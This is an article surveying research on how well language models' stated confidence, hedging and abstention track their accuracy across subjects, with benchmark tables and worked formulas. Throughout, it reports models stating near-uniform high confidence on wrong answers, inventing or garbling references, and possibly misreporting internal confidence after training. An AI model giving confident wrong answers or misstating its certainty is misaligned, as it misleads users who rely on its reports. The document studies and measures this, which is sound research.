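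The exam results don't show whether confidence varies between branches of medicine, because Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues give no confidence figures by specialty, and some specialties had as few as ten questions. Accuracy did vary. The smallest model got 49% of the orthopaedics questions right, while the others got at least 80%. The researchers also compared a general model, Gemma 3, with MedGemma, a version that Google had trained further on medicine. MedGemma was about five points less confident and two points less accurate, and its confidence was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

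### Models from 2026

Most of these models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on the same exams. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Average accuracy ranged from 83% in applied and professional subjects to 92% in the humanities. Stated confidence picked out individual errors better in some groups of subjects than in others, but accuracy varied so little that even a model that always stated 90% would look reasonable in every group. A useful test of newer models therefore needs questions they still get wrong.

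ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 such questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions cover four types of task: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recalling an exact word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each has four options, so a model that guesses and honestly says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

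The 15 models' scores varied widely, and five models did worse than honest guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, used the whole range of confidence, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than honest guessing, and was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

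Language models therefore don't inevitably express the same confidence in every domain. Even Flash-Lite's stated confidence varied. It was either about 25% or at least 80% for most answers, and slightly too low on the unknowable questions. Those may be the easiest case, though, because a question about a kiosk in Madrid obviously can't be answered from memory. Flash-Lite was far too confident when asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, which looks like an ordinary question about a famous text. This fits the contrast between LifeEval and the logic puzzles, in which some models lowered their confidence only when the difficulty was apparent.

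A more recent test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), shows that a frontier model can still state nearly the same confidence for every answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In the test's basic condition, these answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. In a harder condition, the model went below 90 on five of 123 answers. The lower ratings were useful, since four of those five answers were wrong, but the model also made 22 errors while stating 90 or more. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers carried a confidence of at least 80.

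Neither test reports confidence for academic subjects such as law or chemistry, but the tests do show that current models vary a great deal in how much of the confidence scale they use. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gives a number of about 98, so its stated confidence can't show whether it is much weaker in some subjects than in others.

### Regression towards the mean

A statistical objection to most of these comparisons is that confidence tends to be less extreme than accuracy where accuracy is unusually low or high. This is regression towards the mean, which underlies the noise explanation.

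One version of the objection is that a domain may rank last partly through bad luck, because the test happened to contain questions the model didn't know. With 86 logic puzzles and an accuracy of 37%, the standard error is about five points, so luck might plausibly account for ten points of a 41-point gap, but it can't account for the rest. Luck plays no part in LifeEval, because the researchers calculate accuracy from life tables.

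Random error in confidence mostly averages out, except near 0% and 100%. If a model's confidence should be 96%, it can be at most four points too high but much further too low, which may explain why models were about five points underconfident on SciQ.

The stronger version of the objection is that confidence responds too little to difficulty. If that were the whole explanation, overconfidence and underconfidence should roughly cancel. They did for the reasoning models in LifeEval, which averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. The chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, so their confidence responded too little to difficulty and was also about 14 points too high overall. GPT-4o mini fits that explanation even less well, because its calibration errors on MMLU-Pro imply that it was overconfident even in biology, its best subject.

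Attributing low responsiveness to regression towards the mean describes the finding without refuting it. It doesn't explain why b is low, or why Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a b of 0.82 on LifeEval and 0.21 on the logic puzzles. If the cause were a fixed amount of noise in how the model produces numbers, the two figures should be closer. A better guess is that the model could judge how difficult the LifeEval questions were but not the logic puzzles, which favors limited self-knowledge over noise as the explanation.

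### Round numbers

Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, which could also make it vary less. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and that more than half of its confidence figures were exactly 95%. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five.

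Rounding confidence to the nearest multiple of five does little harm by itself, because it changes a figure by at most 2.5 points. A model limited to such multiples can still report 40% in law and 90% in biology. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a multiple of five in 99% of its LifeEval answers, and its hard-easy coefficient was 0.33. Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o always gave one, yet their coefficients were 0.996 and 0.60. The problem arises when a model picks nearly all its round numbers from the top of the scale.

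That habit may hide real differences in what the model computes. Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered finer distinctions by weighting each possible digit by the probability the model gave it, instead of using only the digits it wrote. For example, a model may write "95" for two answers but give "85" a higher probability for one than for the other. The improvement was modest, and a user who sees only "95" doesn't benefit from it.

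### How much depends on the way of asking

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on single-answer questions, which it got right 48% of the time. On the same questions, its average stated confidence was 95% when they asked for an answer and a confidence together, 82% when they asked for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and 64% when they asked it afterwards to rate its own answer. Anyone who reports that a model is overconfident by a certain number of points therefore needs to say how the researchers asked.

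Rewording the request for confidence matters much less. Karmakar and Chatterjee changed the sentence structure and asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. All five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, with shifts of under ten points for four of them. Zong and colleagues tried four confidence scales with GPT-4o mini on factual questions and found calibration errors between 38 and 41 points with each.

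Kim and Kang found that changing the text before an answer changed its token probability, which averaged 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Because this effect was on token probability, it doesn't change the averages of stated confidence by subject. It is also less of a concern for the medical exam, because it was much weaker for most models when they chose among lettered options.

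Another part of the study gives more reason to doubt stated confidence. When models rated answers supplied to them, they gave correct answers only about six points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its usual form instead of a less common one added 11 points. Familiar wording thus raised confidence more than correctness did. The models could give low numbers, since answers of the wrong kind altogether got only 18%. But "Article 26" and "Article 29" are both the right kind of answer to a question about a statute and look equally familiar, so a model's confidence may not show which is correct.

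Processing errors can produce false patterns too. Cacioli originally described OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B as having unusually uninformative confidence, but 980 of its 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the software had inserted when it couldn't find a number. Without them, the model's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.80. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, one wording produced almost no readable confidence figures from Mistral 7B on three of the five tests. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses in which a model had written something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". These were too few to change the averages, but they included some of the clearest expressions of doubt in the data.

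The most serious challenge comes from the experiment in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that separated confidence from answering. The researchers showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then obtained the answers in a separate prompt. This lowered the models' confidence and made it vary more between domains. Between high-school biology and expert chemistry, GPT-4o's confidence fell by at least 34 points, compared with at most 14 when it answered first, although the drop in accuracy was nearly the same in both setups. Llama's and Claude's confidence fell by at least 22 points. For all three models, the drop was at least twice as large as when they answered first.

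With the new procedure, Llama's calibration error fell from 51 points to 22 in expert chemistry but rose from 1 to 17 in college biology. Even so, the result shows that these models' near-uniform confidence came partly from asking for it together with an answer. The models had some usable information about which sets of questions were hard, but they used less of it when they had just given an answer, which is when people normally see a chatbot's confidence. That information need not have been about the models' own abilities, since anyone can see from its vocabulary that graduate chemistry is difficult.

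## Hedging and refusal in ordinary answers

When a chatbot doesn't give a numerical confidence level, people have to judge how sure it is from its wording and from whether it answers at all. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots passages from news articles and asked them for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Even if all of those hedges were in wrong answers, about 89% of the wrong answers would have had no hedge.

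### Scoring how sure a sentence sounds

Comparing confidence across domains requires a way to score how decisive the wording is. Gani and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores on short texts had a correlation of 0.88 with averaged human ratings. A score therefore approximates an average reader's judgment, and individual readers can differ widely. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

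When an answer makes n claims, its faithfulness depends on the average gap between wording and intrinsic confidence:

F = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |Dᵢ − Cᵢ|

where Dᵢ is the decisiveness of claim i and Cᵢ is the intrinsic confidence. Suppose a chatbot states flatly that the Coriolis effect bends the winds and that Article 26 governs cross-border transfers, so D is 1 for both. If it repeats the first claim in 98% of fresh samples and the second in only 40%, F is 1 − (0.02 + 0.60)/2 = 0.69. If it had written "possibly Article 26", with a decisiveness of 0.4, F would be 0.99.

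A model with high intrinsic confidence in nearly all its answers can get a high average faithfulness score by never hedging. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced cMFG to deal with this (the "c" stands for "conditional"). It sorts answers into equally wide bins by intrinsic confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and gives every bin the same weight. The few low-confidence answers then count as much as the many high-confidence ones. A score of 1 is perfect.

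What a poor score looks like takes some working out. If intrinsic confidence fills the whole range from 0 to 1 and the wording always has the same decisiveness d, then

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

A model that never hedges (d = 1) scores 0.5, while one that attaches the same moderate hedge to every answer (d = 0.5) scores 0.75, although its wording is just as unrelated to its confidence. A score in the 0.7s is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges the answers it is less confident in.

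### Reasoning models

Gani and colleagues applied these measures to reasoning models, scoring each step of the written reasoning instead of the final answer. The models' confidence covered only part of the range from 0 to 1, so the researchers used a variant of cMFG limited to that part. Most scores fell between 0.64 and 0.78, but uniform wording could also produce scores in that range.

Correlations are more informative here, but they depend on how internal confidence is measured. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities and only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. Token probabilities depend partly on an answer's exact wording, which may explain some of the higher correlation.

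The study's results can also show whether a model's wording changes with its accuracy across domains. The table gives results for QwQ-32B and for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Question set | DeepSeek-R1-8B accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-8B decisiveness | QwQ-32B accuracy | QwQ-32B decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
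| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories and puzzles) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B's working sounded slightly more confident on the expert questions, where it got 6% right, than on legal reasoning, where it got 76% right. A straight line fitted to confidence against accuracy across the five question sets has a slope of 0.03 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.16 for QwQ-32B. GPT-4o mini's stated confidence had a slope of 0.14 across academic subjects, similar to QwQ-32B's. The comparison is loose because there are only five sets, and a model can be right to state a step of its working without hedging even when its final answer is wrong.

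Intrinsic confidence, measured by repeated sampling, hardly changed either. DeepSeek-R1-8B's was 0.75 on legal reasoning and 0.65 on the expert questions. Even wording that matched this confidence perfectly would have given readers little warning of the 70-point drop in accuracy.

Reasoning models can sound more cautious without being less confident. Their working includes phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which a reader could mistake for self-knowledge. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. After this training, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B on SuperGPQA fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its intrinsic confidence, measured with the help of hidden states, stayed above 0.9. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

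The score of 0.88 is unimpressive because the original model almost never hedged and its internal confidence was almost always high. Prompting the reasoning models to use more faithful wording barely changed their average score, even with a prompt that had helped ordinary models.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if they differ from human usage. If answers containing "probably" were consistently right 70% of the time, readers could learn to interpret the word. But it would need to indicate the same accuracy in every domain, and the model would have to use it more often in domains where the model is weaker.

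Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, asked seven models to express their confidence in words while answering seven question sets, including general knowledge, school mathematics, medicine and American case law. They recorded how often each phrase accompanied a right answer. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase corresponded to about 65% accuracy on that set.

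The researchers then used these figures to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8 points when the questions came from the same set and 18 points when they came from a different one. The models' numerical confidence had an average error of 17 points. For six of the seven models, hedges carried over from another domain were less reliable than their numerical confidence.

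The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Probably" therefore indicated a lower chance of being right in a hard domain than in an easy one, which amounts to uniform verbal confidence across domains. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between question sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, so a phrase that went with a model's best answers in medicine might go with mediocre ones in law.

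These results can't distinguish inconsistent use of hedging words from faulty internal confidence. A model might use "probably" only for answers it would repeat 70% of the time, and those answers might be wrong more often in law than in other fields. Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore measured intrinsic confidence instead of accuracy in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They sampled further responses to each question and counted how many did not contradict the original sentence. Their study covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets.

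The meanings of hedging phrases still shifted between question sets. Averaged over the 13 models, the intrinsic confidence behind a phrase differed from the predicted value by 0.12 within a question set and by 0.20 between sets. The figures were 0.11 and 0.26 for GPT-5, and 0.08 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used hedges most consistently.

Most models kept their phrases in a similar order between sets, with rank correlations of about 0.7 or more. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from whether they use "likely" or "perhaps".

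For several models, including GPT-5, the intrinsic confidence behind the same phrase also tended to be lower on question sets where accuracy was lower. Their internal state changed somewhat with difficulty while their wording stayed the same. This fits the explanation that training taught the models to misreport their confidence, but it would also happen if training had never given them a fixed scale of hedges. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the intrinsic confidence behind a phrase had almost no relationship to accuracy across question sets.

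Both studies invited the models to hedge, so they show how models use hedges on request and probably overstate how much hedging an ordinary user sees.

### Hedging by subject and situation

Tone can also vary between subjects for reasons unrelated to confidence. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 100 questions from each of several MMLU subject areas and recorded whether each response expressed confidence in words, numbers, both or neither. The way responses expressed confidence differed greatly between subjects and between models, and the same model could be much better calibrated in one subject than in another.

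Findings by Ulmer and colleagues suggest that a model may hedge more in one subject than another because human writers do. They counted expressions of confidence in several kinds of text and found "100%" especially often in newspaper articles, which quote people who are completely certain. "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The models also tended to favor the hedges that were most frequent in these texts, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53, though the researchers don't know whether the models trained on these collections.

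Social setting also affects how much models hedge. Ulmer and colleagues asked the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty in the strictly hierarchical situations, whereas most rarely did so in a neutral setting. Their calibration changed as well. A difference in tone between legal and medical answers therefore doesn't prove that a model can detect where it is weak. Preference training also influences hedging, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

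### Declining to answer

Abstention is easier to score than tone because a grader only has to decide whether a model gave an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of abstention by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

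The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, and adds that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. This leaves little room for hedges such as "probably", so the model has to either answer without qualification or not answer. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coke, the fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is graded as right, "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

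If c, p, i and a are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and unattempted questions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so answering raises a model's score on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

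In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table compares four of those models with the current leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Some of the figures were calculated from the published ones using the formulas above. The last column excludes partial answers and refusals.

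| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right answers among those right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 87% |

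Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so easier questions don't explain the improvement. Fable 5.2 fails to give a fully correct answer to 21 questions in every 100, and on about 12 of those it gives a wrong answer despite the instruction to admit ignorance. Its hallucination rate is slightly higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier, although the two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable. Most of the gain between these two models came from knowing more. Yona and colleagues argue that progress in factual accuracy generally has also come mostly from knowing more, and that models have improved much less at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

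However, the hallucination rate can make a model look worse than it is. Fable 5.2 was right in 87% of the answers it gave that were either right or wrong, so answering was usually worth the risk. Even a model that could perfectly estimate its chance of being right would give some wrong answers under this scoring rule. This defense applies less to GPT-5, because fewer than half of its answers were right and it would have scored higher by declining every question.

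Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives a wrong answer to no more than about four or five questions in 100. It presumably knows less than Fable 5.2, because with so few wrong answers, an accuracy above about 66% would have put it among the top three entries by net score, and those are all versions of Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%, so a model doesn't need to know much to avoid wrong answers.

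A model with a low hallucination rate may still be less useful if it declines questions it would have got right. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, within the usual range for factual questions. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. They recommend hedged answers instead, because an answer marked as a guess keeps the useful information.

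The test covers six domains but provides little evidence on whether models abstain more where they are weaker. Artificial Analysis charts each domain by net score only, and neither its site nor the 2025 paper gives hallucination rates by domain. The chart's colors rank models against one another within a domain, so they don't show whether a model is better at law or at health.

A net score also mixes how much a model knows with how often it declines to answer. A model that gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong scores zero, as does one that gets 30 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 40. Outsiders can't easily separate the two in each domain, because Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of the original questions and warn that this sample is too small for results by domain.

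### References by academic field

A reference has no natural place for a hedge, because it lists authors, a title, a journal and a year in the same format whether or not the work exists. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked nearly 70,000 of them against three scholarly databases. The share that failed the check was 26.6% in natural language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to training data, since AI papers are freely available online while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

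These figures overstate how often references were invented outright. A reference passed only if its title, authors and year matched a database record with a score of at least 80 out of 100. Of those that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of the 75 references checked in that range were real. Another 31% of the failures were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled no publication in the databases. The 50.1% for structural engineering probably consists largely of real papers with garbled details, but the exact share is unknown because this breakdown combines all four fields.

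Naser made each request for references three times. References that a model gave only once matched a database record 29% of the time, while those it gave at least twice matched 89% of the time. Repetition is a standard measure of intrinsic confidence, so the models had a useful internal signal, but a reader who saw only one list of references could not see it.

Listing fewer references can also be a form of caution. GPT-5-mini gave about half as many as most of the other models, and 11% of its references failed, compared with 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave nearly twice as many as GPT-5-mini. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the models added formal ones.

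### Longer conversations

Most chatbot answers contain more than one fact. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. The models were prompted to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the source, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or didn't support it. In programming, the judge instead marked a whole response as a hallucination if it used software packages or functions that don't exist. The table shows hallucination rates for two models with and without web search.

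| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Without web search, both models were much less reliable in research and medicine than in law. But law was among GPT-4o mini's worst subjects on the MMLU-Pro exam, so a domain's ranking depends heavily on the task. Many of the legal questions here resemble bar exam questions about general rules, while the research and medical questions require knowledge of particular papers and guidelines.

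Most of the errors concerned what the cited sources said. In the research domain, 39% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, but 84% attributed something to a source that did not support it. A reader who checked only that the cited paper existed would miss most of these errors. With web search, Opus 4.5's error rates were nearly equal in all four domains, though the programming rate is per response and the others are per claim.

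Fan and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer more often in some domains than in others. They wrote 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science, some about real but obscure things and others about things they had invented. The models declined far more often than in the long conversations, but hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain. With only 50 questions of each kind, the experiment could have missed small differences.

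In the arts and research, where Fan and colleagues could compare questions about invented and real subjects directly, the models were more likely to decline a question about an invented artwork or paper than one about an obscure real one. They suggest that an invented title doesn't appear in the training data, while an obscure real one appears just enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, models are more likely to give a confident wrong answer about Saudi Arabia's data protection law than about a law that doesn't exist.

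## Whether models can tell where they are weak

A chatbot could know which domains it is weak in, or it could know which of its answers within a domain are wrong. With the first kind of knowledge, it could doubt "Article 26" because it is bad at obscure statutes, and it would lower its confidence in everything it writes about them. With the second, it could doubt this answer while being sure of others about the same law.

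A model can have either ability without the other. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the model that states 90% in domain A and 50% in domain B has an AUROC of 0.74, although within each domain it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Another model might give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones in both law and science. Its average confidence could still be 85% in each, even though it is far less accurate in law. An AUROC calculated over all domains together mixes the two abilities, so researchers have to test them separately.

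### Early evidence and its transfer to new tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mostly used base models of up to 52 billion parameters, so post-training could not yet have weakened any internal signal.

In one test, researchers had a model answer a question and then judge its answer "True" or "False", taking the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Without worked examples, this figure was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts first also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. These results support the second ability, but *When Should a Language Model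 Trust Itself?* (2026) notes that later studies found that the reliability of such signals depends strongly on the prompt and on how researchers extract the confidence.

In another test, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share were correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The model predicted 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question.

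P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. Other tasks were a harder test for a predictor trained only on trivia. The table compares that predictor with one trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
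| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

In arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked questions even better than it did in trivia, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. Its probabilities separated the sums the model would get wrong from those it would get right, but didn't match the model's overall accuracy. On the passages, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that results from always predicting 50%.

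These mistakes were mostly underconfidence, whereas users usually see overconfidence. More varied training helped the predictor rank the school mathematics problems but also made it overconfident instead of underconfident. In both cases, the predictor misjudged overall accuracy in a domain it had not been trained on, even where it ranked the questions within that domain fairly well.

### Estimating accuracy by subject

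Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, tested the first ability directly. They gave 18 models 500 multiple-choice questions from 20 MMLU subjects and asked each model, separately, what share of questions it would get right in each subject. The score is one minus the average error:

score = 1 − (1/n) Σ |estimated accuracy − actual accuracy|

where n is the number of subjects. A model whose estimates are wrong by 20 points on average scores 0.80.

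The researchers compared these estimates with several alternatives that used different amounts of information. The least informed alternative was a guess of 50% for every subject. In the most informed, the model received its true accuracy figures and only had to repeat them. In between, the model read a record of 50 questions, each followed by a comment from a simulated user. Each user was an expert in three subjects and gave little usable feedback on the rest.

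For 14 of the 18 models, estimates made without any record beat a constant guess of 50%, by 12 points on average. Beating 50% was easy, because 15 of the models got at least 75% of the questions right, so a constant guess of about 85% would have done it too. Testing for domain-uniform confidence requires checking whether a model's estimates are higher in its strong subjects than in its weak ones.

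Yin and colleagues measure this by subtracting each model's average estimate from its estimates and its average accuracy from its accuracy figures, which leaves only the differences between subjects. A model that gave the same estimate for every subject would then have an error equal to the typical distance between its accuracy in a subject and its average accuracy. By the published figures, 12 of the 18 models did worse than this, five did better and one did equally well. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with an error of 4.2 points against 5.1 for a constant estimate. GLM-5.1 did much worse, with 13.3 against 5.0.

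For most of these models, a user would have done better to ignore the model's estimates for each subject and use one figure for all of them. The estimates may still have contained some information, because a model could rank subjects correctly by how hard they are for it but exaggerate the differences so much that a single figure would be more accurate.

In a smaller test with ten MMLU-Pro subjects, GPT-5.4 predicted that its accuracy would be between 80% and 88% in every subject, but its actual accuracy ranged from 40% in mathematics and physics to 80% in economics and psychology. A line fitted to these figures gives a responsiveness b of about 0.06. With only 15 questions per subject, luck could account for much of the spread in accuracy, and b might well be higher in a larger test. Luck can't account for the gap between the model's overall prediction of 84% and its overall accuracy of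 60%.

GPT-5.5's estimates varied more, but in the wrong direction. It predicted 70% in physics and 82% in business, then got all 15 physics questions and 12 of the 15 business questions right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less confident about engineering than about history but did better in engineering. This may be because people tend to describe physics and engineering as hard, and the models repeat that description even though it no longer fits their own abilities.

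The estimates also depend on how researchers ask. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy in the 20 MMLU subjects by 68 points on average. On the MMLU-Pro subjects, it predicted an average of 86% and scored 86%. This difference would be hard to explain if the model were reporting a stable belief about its abilities.

All 18 models repeated supplied statistics without error, so the trouble isn't in stating the figures. The strongest models can also work them out. In a further test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read a complete and correct record of which answers had been right, and their estimates were off by only about one point. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was off by about 16 points even with that record.

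When the models had only patchy feedback from simulated users, however, their estimates were on average seven points further from the truth than their estimates with no record. Strong models can therefore summarize their past performance, but Xiao and colleagues point out that models ordinarily have no reliable record of it.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether estimating accuracy separately for each subject helps predict later results. In six set-ups, models with access to tools answered four questions per subject and then four more. The models' own prior estimates for each subject predicted the second four results better than a single overall accuracy figure in only one set-up. Each subject's score on the first four questions did so in two. With so few questions per subject, chance would often have hidden even a real difference between subjects.

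### Finding the wrong answers within a subject

The evidence for the second ability is stronger, though the ability varies by subject. In the largest comparison, the *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli sorted 1,500 MMLU questions into six groups of 250 and calculated the AUROC of 33 models' stated confidence within each. The average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Factual recall, social subjects and the humanities fell between 0.69 and 0.70.

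Even the lowest of these figures is better than chance, but it leaves many errors with more confidence than correct answers.

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly secure. Applied subjects came first in all 500 resamplings of the questions, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two in more than 90% of them. The order of the other groups could easily be due to chance. The models also made the most mistakes in applied subjects, and confidence was not generally less informative where accuracy was lower. A model can therefore be weak in a subject while its confidence still helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones there.

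Results for a single model are much less reliable. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern across the six groups, the typical correlation between the halves was only 0.16. The main reason is probably that good models make few mistakes. The median was 20 errors per model and group, too few to estimate an AUROC precisely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485, roughly chance, in natural science, but its run was incomplete and Cacioli treats all such profiles as exploratory.

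The subject groups are also a matter of convenience. Models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well in one subject were no more likely to do so in another subject from the same group than in one from a different group. The results also may not carry over to other ways of asking. Twenty of the models had taken another test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and their performance on it had no correlation with their AUROC in the Atlas.

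AUROC can rise from one model to the next without an improvement in self-knowledge. It rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli took the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of them and was eight points less confident on those it still got wrong, so it had become better at doubting its mistakes. The rise was larger for Google's Gemma, from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. But the newer Gemma corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors and was nearly as confident as before about the rest, so the improvement came mostly from having fewer mistakes to detect.

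#### Token probabilities

Stated confidence may miss information that a model has internally, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, examined token probabilities in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. The four models produced 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence in each answer by its token probability, corrected for length.

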